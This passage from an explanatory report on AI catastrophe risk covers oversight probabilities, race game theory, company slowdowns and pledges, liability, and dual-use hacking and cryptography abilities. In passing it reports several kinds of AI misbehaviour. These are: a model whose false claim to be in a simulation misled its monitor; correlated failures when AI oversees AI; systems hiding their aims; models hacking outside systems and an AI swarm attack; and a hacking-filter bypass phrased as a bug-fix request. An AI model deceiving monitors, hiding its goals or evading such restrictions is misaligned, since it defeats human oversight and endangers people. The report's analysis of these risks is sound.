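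Dung and Mai also found a more promising pair of techniques. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers alter the internal patterns that represent ideas such as honesty. If developers can combine them, the two techniques together cover every condition on the list except bad generalisation. Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by reasoning about the techniques, not by testing them, and they call the analysis exploratory.

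There is some experimental evidence that AI systems share weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, using 23 models, produce 48 versions of the same program. The versions often failed in the same places. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, which is a problem for any plan to have each generation of AI check the next. Anthropic's monitor failed in a similar way when it accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation, so the mistake that misled the model also made the check on it fail.

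Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, applies the point to the survival stories. If AI becomes extremely powerful, people will probably need AI to help watch it, and that works only if the AI doing the watching is aligned. Suppose half of oversight's 50% chance of success comes from methods of this kind. Once alignment has failed, those methods are gone, oversight's chance drops to 25%, and the risk rises by half:

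0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

If a ban also counts as a crude form of oversight, the figure rises to 10.4%. Cappelen and colleagues could reply that their 50% for oversight already assumed that alignment and a ban had failed. Grossi's criticism still applies to how people choose such numbers, because someone who picks 50% for lack of better knowledge has probably not excluded the methods that would fail along with alignment.

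### Can oversight last for thousands of years?

Cappelen and colleagues have three main reasons for doubting that oversight can keep humanity safe in the long run.

One argument is that nearly every safety method has a bottleneck, a point where it depends on something fallible. A human supervisor can miss a warning, a shutdown switch can fail, and a programmer can make a mistake in the monitoring code. Some risk therefore always remains.

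Another objection is that the safeguards together would have to be almost perfect. Oversight would have to work for thousands of years, across many systems in different places, as they became more powerful.

Better AI might also improve safety methods, which could help people meet that standard. The third reason is a reply to this hope. Cappelen and colleagues expect the balance between safety and danger to fluctuate, because new abilities will sometimes arrive before anyone has learned to control them. They think enough dangerous periods would eventually be fatal, even if safety is ahead most of the time. They also expect developers who had a perfectly controlled system to be tempted to give up a little control for a lot more power.

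The paper does not include yearly figures, but the claim that small risks accumulate is easy to test. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the risks in successive years, given survival up to then, the chance of surviving *n* years is

(1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₙ)

If the risk is a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 90% chance, the risk could be no more than about one in 9,500 every year. This supports Cappelen and colleagues, although the same 0.1% leaves a 97% chance of surviving the next 30 years.

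The result is very different if the risk falls. Suppose it starts at 1%, ten times as high, and drops by a tenth each year, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The yearly risks add up to only 10%, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 90%. A risk can therefore stay above zero for all time without making disaster certain. Disaster is certain only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, and even then it may take an extremely long time. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit, but the chance of surviving 1,000 years is still about 93%.

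Fallible bottlenecks are therefore not enough to make disaster likely, and the case for expecting it depends mostly on the argument about fluctuation. Suppose that once a century some new ability puts the annual risk back up to 1%, after which it falls by a tenth a year as before. Each episode reduces the remaining chance of survival by about a tenth. After ten episodes, over 1,000 years, the chance is down to 37%, the same as with a constant annual risk of 0.1%. The long-term risk depends on whether dangerous new abilities would keep arriving for centuries, or whether AI would mature and people would learn to test each new ability before using it. Cappelen and colleagues have good reasons to expect some fluctuation, but they have not shown that it would continue forever at the same strength.

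A weakness shared by several safeguards makes disaster more likely than if they failed independently, because a disaster has to get past all of them. Over 1,000 years, though, one failure is enough, so disaster is less likely if the risk in each year has the same cause. If a yearly risk of 0.1% comes from a single 0.1% chance that the shutdown system was faulty from the start, the risk over the whole period is still only 0.1%.

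### Does splitting a forecast into stages bias it?

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, objects to the way people often use such calculations. A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and divided the path to extinction from misaligned AI into five stages. He gave humanity a 10% chance of escaping at the first, then 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, which left a risk of

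0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

Harms sees here what Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. People who imagine reaching a late stage often don't revise their beliefs enough. If four safeguards have already failed, the fifth is probably in trouble too. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome. For example, Bentham's Bulldog put the risk from misuse at 8%, more than three times his figure for misalignment. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, which can make anything look unlikely if there are enough stages.

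Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and replied that he had estimated each stage's probability assuming the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms thinks that stating this assumption doesn't ensure the estimates reflect it. He also shows that splitting a risk into stages can push the estimate up. Someone who divides the next century into years, and thinks a 99% chance of surviving each one is reasonable, will conclude that superintelligence has a 63% chance of killing everyone.

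Multiplying conditional chances is still valid, and Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful. But his objection suggests that the moderate optimist's 6.25% may be too low. Grossi gives an example of how arbitrary such figures can be. Adding a fifth layer for survival stories nobody has thought of, with a 50% chance, halves the risk to about 3.1%. Splitting that layer into four unknown stories with a 50% chance each lowers the risk to 0.4%, without any new information about AI.

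In a published reply to the survival stories, Dung worries about the opposite error, that people will overestimate the risk because they overlook ways to survive. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, none aligned with human goals, that keep one another from seizing control. He proposes treating the survival-story estimate as an upper bound on the risk. The traditional method, adding up the chances of particular disasters, would give a lower bound, since people will miss some disasters too. If the lower bound came out above the upper one, at least one estimate would have to be wrong.

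Cappelen and colleagues replied to Dung and four other critics in December 2025. They accepted that their estimate is in principle an upper bound and were happy to add a fifth story for worlds with many AIs. But they doubt that the estimate is far too high, because a host who lists the obvious reasons a friend might miss a party will usually have listed the real one. Superintelligence is much less familiar than parties, so this comparison is weaker than it looks. The estimate is an upper bound only if the probabilities people put into it are right. If people treat related safeguards as independent, the true risk could be higher.

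Dung's fifth story may not be very reassuring either. In Cappelen and colleagues' simplest model, each superintelligence has some chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity's survival depends on that chance. If there are many, the aligned ones bargain for a proportionate share of the world's resources, and people survive on that. But the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, and the aligned ones might be weaker because making them safe had reduced their abilities.

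Svarc's *Defending Alignment* (2025) disputes one of the inputs, the chance of alignment. He argues that conflicting goals do not lead to destruction, since countries have conflicting goals and rarely annihilate one another. An AI might want some power without wanting it at any price, just as a father wants enough money to care for his children but doesn't always want more. Cappelen and colleagues sympathised but replied that peace between countries depends partly on deterrence, and people may be unable to deter something far more powerful than they are. They also said that they needed only to lower the chance of alignment, not to prove that it would fail. The disagreement matters a good deal to the result, since raising the moderate optimist's chance of alignment from 50% to 90% would cut the risk from 6.25% to 1.25%.

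Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that a technical plateau would make people safe. She argues that fairly weak AI, spread through banks, armies and governments, could make all of them fragile until some shock brought them down together, as banks became fragile before the financial crisis. Cappelen and colleagues answered that AI able to cause extinction in this way would count as extremely powerful under their definition, so there would have been no plateau. Their formula therefore still holds, but a technical plateau is harder to achieve than the name suggests, and estimates of its probability should account for this.

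### Should people prevent small accidents?

One safeguard can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a powerful AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city, and a safety technology that stops it. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned the research in time. Much safety work may therefore make a ban less likely, because it prevents the small accidents that could prompt one.

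They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, because an accident does harm of its own and preventing any particular one may hardly affect the chance of a ban. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means being ready to turn an accident or near miss into support for a ban. They think an accident is more likely to build this support if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if nobody can plausibly claim that a small change to the system would have prevented it. Larger accidents are more persuasive but also less likely.

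Grossi adds that a ban could backfire if it failed. Research might lose its funding after an accident, and a powerful AI built largely by other AIs might still appear when oversight methods were out of date. He thinks something similar happened with nuclear power, where disasters led to funding cuts for safer reactors that might have replaced old designs.

Critics have also objected on moral grounds. Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who wants a ban and deliberately enforces safety rules loosely, hoping for an accident that will win support. The regulator would be using the victims merely as a means. Cappelen and colleagues replied that they do not support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. Yet their original paper comes uncomfortably close to the regulator's reasoning when it suggests that people who take the strategy seriously may have reason to prefer holding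 companies liable after an accident to licensing AI systems beforehand, partly because liability is less likely to prevent accidents.

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, think the biggest problem is practical, since a system that hides its aims may give no serious warning shot. They would rather draw on anger about jobs lost to AI, and accept that this might mean allowing, or even speeding up, rapid automation. Cappelen and colleagues replied that labour unrest has usually delayed automation without stopping it for good. The one lasting exception they give is New Jersey, which still bans drivers from pumping their own petrol. Rapid automation would also make AI harder to remove.

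The Hugging Face attack shows how an accident can lead to repairs instead of a ban. AI clearly caused it, but the damage was limited, and OpenAI could point to missing safeguards.

Whether preventing small accidents does more harm than good depends on what else people gain by it. The moderate optimist puts the risk at 6.25%. If an accident raised the chance of a ban from 50% to 60%, the risk would fall to 5%. But if people learned enough from preventing accidents to raise the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 60%, the risk would also fall to 5%, and there would be no accident victims. Nobody has measured either effect.

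## Do companies and governments have reasons not to reduce the risk?

Companies competing to build advanced AI have reasons to take more risk than they would if they could all agree on a limit. In September 2026 the heads of four leading companies publicly supported slowing down. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed some training or releases, but no law or enforceable agreement required them to continue.

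### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, expresses the worry about competition as a mathematical game in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

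A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so the cut brings an expected gain of *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams go on cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

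*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. It improves as *μ* rises, because a team then wins mostly through skill and gains little by skimping on precautions. With *μ* at 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
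|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is higher when teams' capabilities are public. The leading team then decides how careful to be based on its lead over the next team, and it takes less care when that lead is small.

The model makes some strong assumptions. It has a single winner, but several companies sell leading AI models today and customers can switch between them. A company that comes second may therefore lose less than it does in the model, unless the leader's AI speeds up its own research so much that nobody can catch up. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds that a disaster in the model hurts every firm equally, which is true of extinction but not of a cyberattack on one company's customers.

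### A game between two firms

A simpler game shows when a firm would rather pause. Two firms each choose whether to race or pause. If both pause, each earns 5. If only one races, it earns 8 and the other earns nothing, with a 5% risk of a disaster that hurts them both. If both race, each earns 4 and the risk is 10%. A firm's expected result is its earnings minus the risk multiplied by the loss it would suffer in a disaster. The numbers are invented, but they give three quite different outcomes depending on the size of that loss.

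| | Earnings | Risk | Result if disaster costs 20 | Result if disaster costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 5 each | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| Only one races: the racer | 8 | 5% | 7 | 3 |
| Only one races: the other firm | 0 | 5% | −1 | −5 |
| Both race | 4 each | 10% | 2 | −6 |

If each firm would lose 20 in a disaster, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. A firm that races gets 7 instead of 5 if its rival pauses, and 2 instead of −1 if its rival races. So both race and end up with 2, although both would have got 5 by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

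If each firm would lose 100 in a disaster, pausing is better whatever the other does. A firm that pauses gets 5 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and −5 instead of −6 if the other doesn't. So neither firm needs a treaty or a regulator to make it pause.

When the cost is between 60 and 80, each firm does best by doing what the other does. At 70, a firm gets 5 if both pause and 4.5 if it races while its rival pauses. If its rival races, it gets −3 by racing too and −3.5 by pausing. Such firms would keep an agreement to pause without the threat of punishment, provided each could see that the other had stopped.

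### Would executives risk their own lives?

A company's leaders would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so their loss from a disaster should be far above 80. The game then predicts that they would stop without being asked. Armstrong and colleagues' model leads to the same conclusion. If a team values winning at 10, losing at 0 and a disaster at −90, its enmity is 0.1, because the gap between winning and losing is a tenth of the gap between winning and disaster. Five such teams that know nothing about one another's abilities would choose complete safety.

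Yet people who say they fear extinction are still building more capable systems. Many may think extinction is less likely than their critics do. In the game, a firm that would lose 100 in a disaster behaves exactly like a firm that would lose 20 but thinks a disaster is five times as likely. Companies also end up with more optimistic staff, because employees who think the risk is too high tend to leave, as Jacob Coxon did.

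Others may think the danger will be there whether or not they race. Joe Benton, who left one of Anthropic's safety teams in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). On this view, if they stop, less conscientious people take their place. Suppose that in the game one racer already brings the full 10% risk. A firm facing a racer then gets 4 minus a tenth of the loss from a disaster if it races, and 0 minus a tenth of that loss if it doesn't. The expected loss is the same either way, so the firm does better by racing however terrible the disaster would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a fuller model, in which the fear of coming second leads players to deploy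 early "regardless of how large the catastrophe is".

This reasoning is much more convincing for the tenth company in a field than for the first or second. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, either company could reduce the danger considerably by stopping, at least for some time.

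Amodei gives a different reason for continuing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that a careful company at the front can make its rivals more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the safety gains don't justify this if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

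Executives may also care about the benefits for reasons other than profit. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he thinks people could die from delaying AI as well as from AI itself.

The race argument is therefore weakest for extinction, because the people taking the risk would share the loss. It works there only if they doubt the danger or think they can't control it. For harms such as fraud, cyberattacks and unemployment, the argument doesn't depend on either belief, because most of the loss falls on people outside the company.

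### Safety pledges and money

Anthropic provides the clearest example of competition weakening a safeguard. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this with a promise to delay a dangerous model only while it was ahead of its competitors. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

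The new rule is what one would expect from a firm that wants to match its rival. It may also be more honest, since the company might not have kept the older promise under pressure. But the older promise was valuable because it did not depend on anyone else. The Next Web's timeline of Anthropic's first half of 2026 lists the change alongside the company's decisions to withhold its most powerful model from the public, to call for an industry-wide slowdown, and then to release the model and file for a stock market listing.

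Kahn (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. The company raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, the largest initial public offering in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its market value reached $2 trillion that day and later settled at about $1.3 trillion. Shareholders now lose money when the company delays a product, and can sell their shares if they dislike its caution.

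In its prospectus, Anthropic warned those same investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a leaked copy reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's directors expect. The sale's success is better evidence that such a warning does not put investors off.

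OpenAI faces similar pressures. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. On the day the report appeared, Altman said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

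### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. By mid-August, all the frontier companies had adopted the word "pacing" and signed the letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, and Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. However, the Hugging Face attack came to light the same month as the letter, so it is hard to separate their effects.

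On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and he feared that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He said a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak then for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now, he thought, even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

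Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's to check its practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

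Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too, an example of the upward pressure Amodei hopes for. Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also backed the call. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Public support is easy to give, though. Musk signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause and founded xAI that same year.

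Governments were less receptive. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports, and China said the plan came from a "Cold War playbook". David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn, who reported the remark, pointed out that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

The administration's position resembles a view that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises. On that view, a government should avoid any rule that slows its own developers and try to slow those of its competitors. A main assumption is that another country is racing or soon will be. Acting on this assumption can make it true, because each government can cite the other's haste to justify its own. The view also treats second place as the worst outcome, which is a mistake if haste will most likely leave nobody in control of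 the winning system. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

On 29 September Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is his preferred term for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei called it "a start". It has no legal force, although its one page of text leaves room for later laws. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that several executives at the meeting, including Microsoft's Satya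 Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, did not sign.

### What the companies have done

OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks in the summer. On 28 September it halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That month it also suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to concentrate on safety, and says it lost real ground to competitors as a result.

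Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning exercises on unreleased models for several weeks after the July disclosures, and also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of those models. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

On 30 November Amodei announced further measures in an essay. Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns its general abilities, from November to January, and he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by then. Smaller-scale research continues. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) calls this a delay, while UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* calls it both a pause and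 a postponement. Amodei says in the essay that no incident prompted the delay, and that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic has paused public releases of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and has delayed full internal use of one of them. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving models to making them safer, is moving more than 100 other employees, and has fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Because these steps cost the company money, they are better evidence of its intent than an essay would be.

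Such delays may still be small compared with the pace of the field. UNN reports that a November METR study found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast because of help from AI. If progress has doubled in speed, a year with a complete six-week stoppage would still bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old pace, and the actual delay is less than a complete stoppage.

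Anthropic has also begun to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the shorter wait to investors who want new models quickly. This fits the race argument, which predicts that a company will follow its own advice only in part when its rivals don't follow it at all.

METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. But Mowshowitz says the promise of access like an employee's has not been fully kept, because evaluators are expensive and annoying to accommodate and the companies have secrets to protect. Without full access, evaluators cannot give a rival much assurance that the company has slowed down.

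Other companies carried on. On 1 December, the day after Anthropic's announcement, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Nobody can recall such a model if someone later finds a fault in it. Amazon broke no promise, since it had not signed the accord.

### What they have only proposed

Amodei now wants a federal law with five parts: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve AI, and pacing of the most advanced AI development. Government agencies, or organisations they license, could block the training or release of a dangerous model, and states could add stricter rules. None of this is law, and neither is his earlier proposal for checkpoints, at which a model that reached a certain level of ability could advance only with evidence that it was safe (NDTV Profit,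 *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*).

Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control.

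Altman and Brockman suggest measuring ability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one did not. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

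OpenAI has promised to publish its own perplexity figures, although they are commercially sensitive. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing them without other measures would be dangerous, because teams take fewer precautions when they know how close their rivals are. It would help only if the companies also agreed to the limits and outsiders could check the figures.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree mainly about who should set standards, and neither proposes a halt. OpenAI's plan relies on standards that companies agree on with each other. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the law to set them, because he does not think anyone should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. OpenAI argues that a company that slows down alone cannot know whether others are doing the same, which is the problem the two firms face in the middle range of the game.

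Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's objection about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, leaving his other two objections, that the benefits of AI are great and that he believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes AI can be built safely.

### Antitrust law

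Even companies that want to slow down together may not be allowed to. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually leave customers with worse products at higher prices. A company can legally slow down by itself, but it can't agree with a rival that both will slow down, even though such an agreement would get them out of a prisoner's dilemma.

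Under US antitrust law, safety is not much of a defence for competitors who agree to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap work would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

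Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

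The subscribers will have to show that the companies had an agreement, not just that several executives said similar things in public. That may be difficult, especially because the companies disagree about what to do. But the suit still gives the companies' lawyers a reason to discourage further joint statements. The signatories of the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, but a president's approval does not protect companies from private lawsuits.

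Governments also have good reasons not to grant waivers freely. A slowdown can protect the companies already in front, and Amodei says coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that suit itself. Limits set by law would not require companies to agree among themselves, and could apply equally to Amazon and others that have promised nothing.

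### Liability

Courts can also make carelessness expensive, because under ordinary liability law a company that fails to take reasonable care must compensate the people it harms. Suppose that in the game a disaster costs each firm 20 directly, and that whoever raced must also pay the victims 80 in total. A lone racer now expects 8 − 0.05 × 100 = 3, which is less than the 5 it would get by pausing. Two racers split the damages and expect 4 − 0.1 × 60 = −2 each, which is worse than the −1 a firm gets by pausing while the other races. Each firm therefore does better by pausing whatever the other does, even without an agreement between them.

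Amodei wants new rules to leave existing liability intact and says that following the rules should not protect a company from being sued. He also thinks liability is not enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

One reason legal liability is not enough is that a company cannot pay out more than it has. If a company worth $1.3 trillion caused $13 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most a tenth, so its owners would have had little reason to guard against the rest. If humanity went extinct, no lawsuit would be possible. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that companies pay for the larger risk while they still can. To set those damages, a court would have to estimate how likely the larger disaster was and how much harm it would have done.

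## Can the harms be separated from the benefits?

A company that fears lawsuits will try to remove the harms from its product and keep the benefits. Sometimes it can't, because the same ability produces both. A model that finds a security flaw in a bank's software so that the bank can fix it could find the same flaw for a thief. Researchers call such an ability dual use. People can reduce the harm from a dual-use ability only by limiting who has it, preparing for its misuse, or doing without it. In practice, more of the harm can often be separated from the benefits than it first seems.

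### Finding flaws in software and codes

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing*, explained that the model's skill in security came directly from its general skill with code. To change a complex program, a model has to understand how it works and where it could break, which an attacker also needs to know. OpenAI made a similar point about GPT-6 Astra and at first let only trusted testers use its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

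Filters have trouble distinguishing harmful uses from legitimate ones. Anthropic built Claude Fable 5 to match the power of its Mythos models, with added restrictions against hacking. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in June the US government told Anthropic of a way around those restrictions, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws. Programmers make that request every day, but the fixes also reveal the weaknesses in every unrepaired copy of the program.

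Anthropic said the demonstration had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, but it shut down all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. More than 40 security specialists protested in a letter that the action had taken the best models away from defenders (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that he feared customers would turn to Chinese suppliers.

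Companies and governments can still influence who finds a flaw first and how fast the repair spreads. By late May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to an update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It or outside firms checked 1,752 apparently serious flaws, of which 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. But maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked it to slow down.

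Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute had objected to the limited release. In remarks collected in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she said that Anthropic gave no rate of false alarms and that withholding the model kept outside experts from checking the company's claims. The May figures partly answer the first complaint, since about 9% of the reported flaws that were checked were false alarms. The second is harder to answer, because the people who could test the model were mostly Anthropic's partners.

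How much a head start helps depends on how quickly people install repairs. Suppose that defenders find a flaw today, attackers find it *h* months later, and a user installs the repair after *r* months. Then

months of exposure = *r* − *h*, or 0 if *r* is less than *h*

If defenders get a six-month head start, a company that updates its software within a month is never exposed, but a hospital that updates its machines once a year is exposed for six months. Over the long run, defenders of software have one advantage, which is that a single repair protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer eventually, but it warns of a dangerous period in which people discover flaws faster than they fix them.

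Codes are harder to repair. Cryptography, which keeps messages and payments private, relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A weakness is a shortcut that helps both an engineer who wants to replace the code and a spy who wants to read the messages. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two such discoveries from July, one in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and one in a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use.

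In a more serious case, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the US government's new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They also moved the deadline for replacing the codes in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

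AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked the companies to suspend this research. The companies appear to be continuing, and argue that a pause would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. Executives use this argument for many kinds of AI work, but it is unusually good here. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so anybody with a strong enough model can look for them, and there is a replacement to move to. Secrecy can only give people more time to make that move. Even the announcement helps rivals slightly, since a shortcut is easier to search for when they know it exists.

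The cryptographer Matthew Green thinks AI has become good at breaking codes at nearly the best possible time (quoted in Willison 2026). The world is already changing its codes, so AI can test the new ones before everybody depends on them, provided it doesn't break all the hard problems that codes rely on at once. But new codes don't protect messages that someone recorded under the old ones and kept. Those secrets will be lost if the shortcut for breaking the old codes becomes widely known.

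### Designing medicines and weapons

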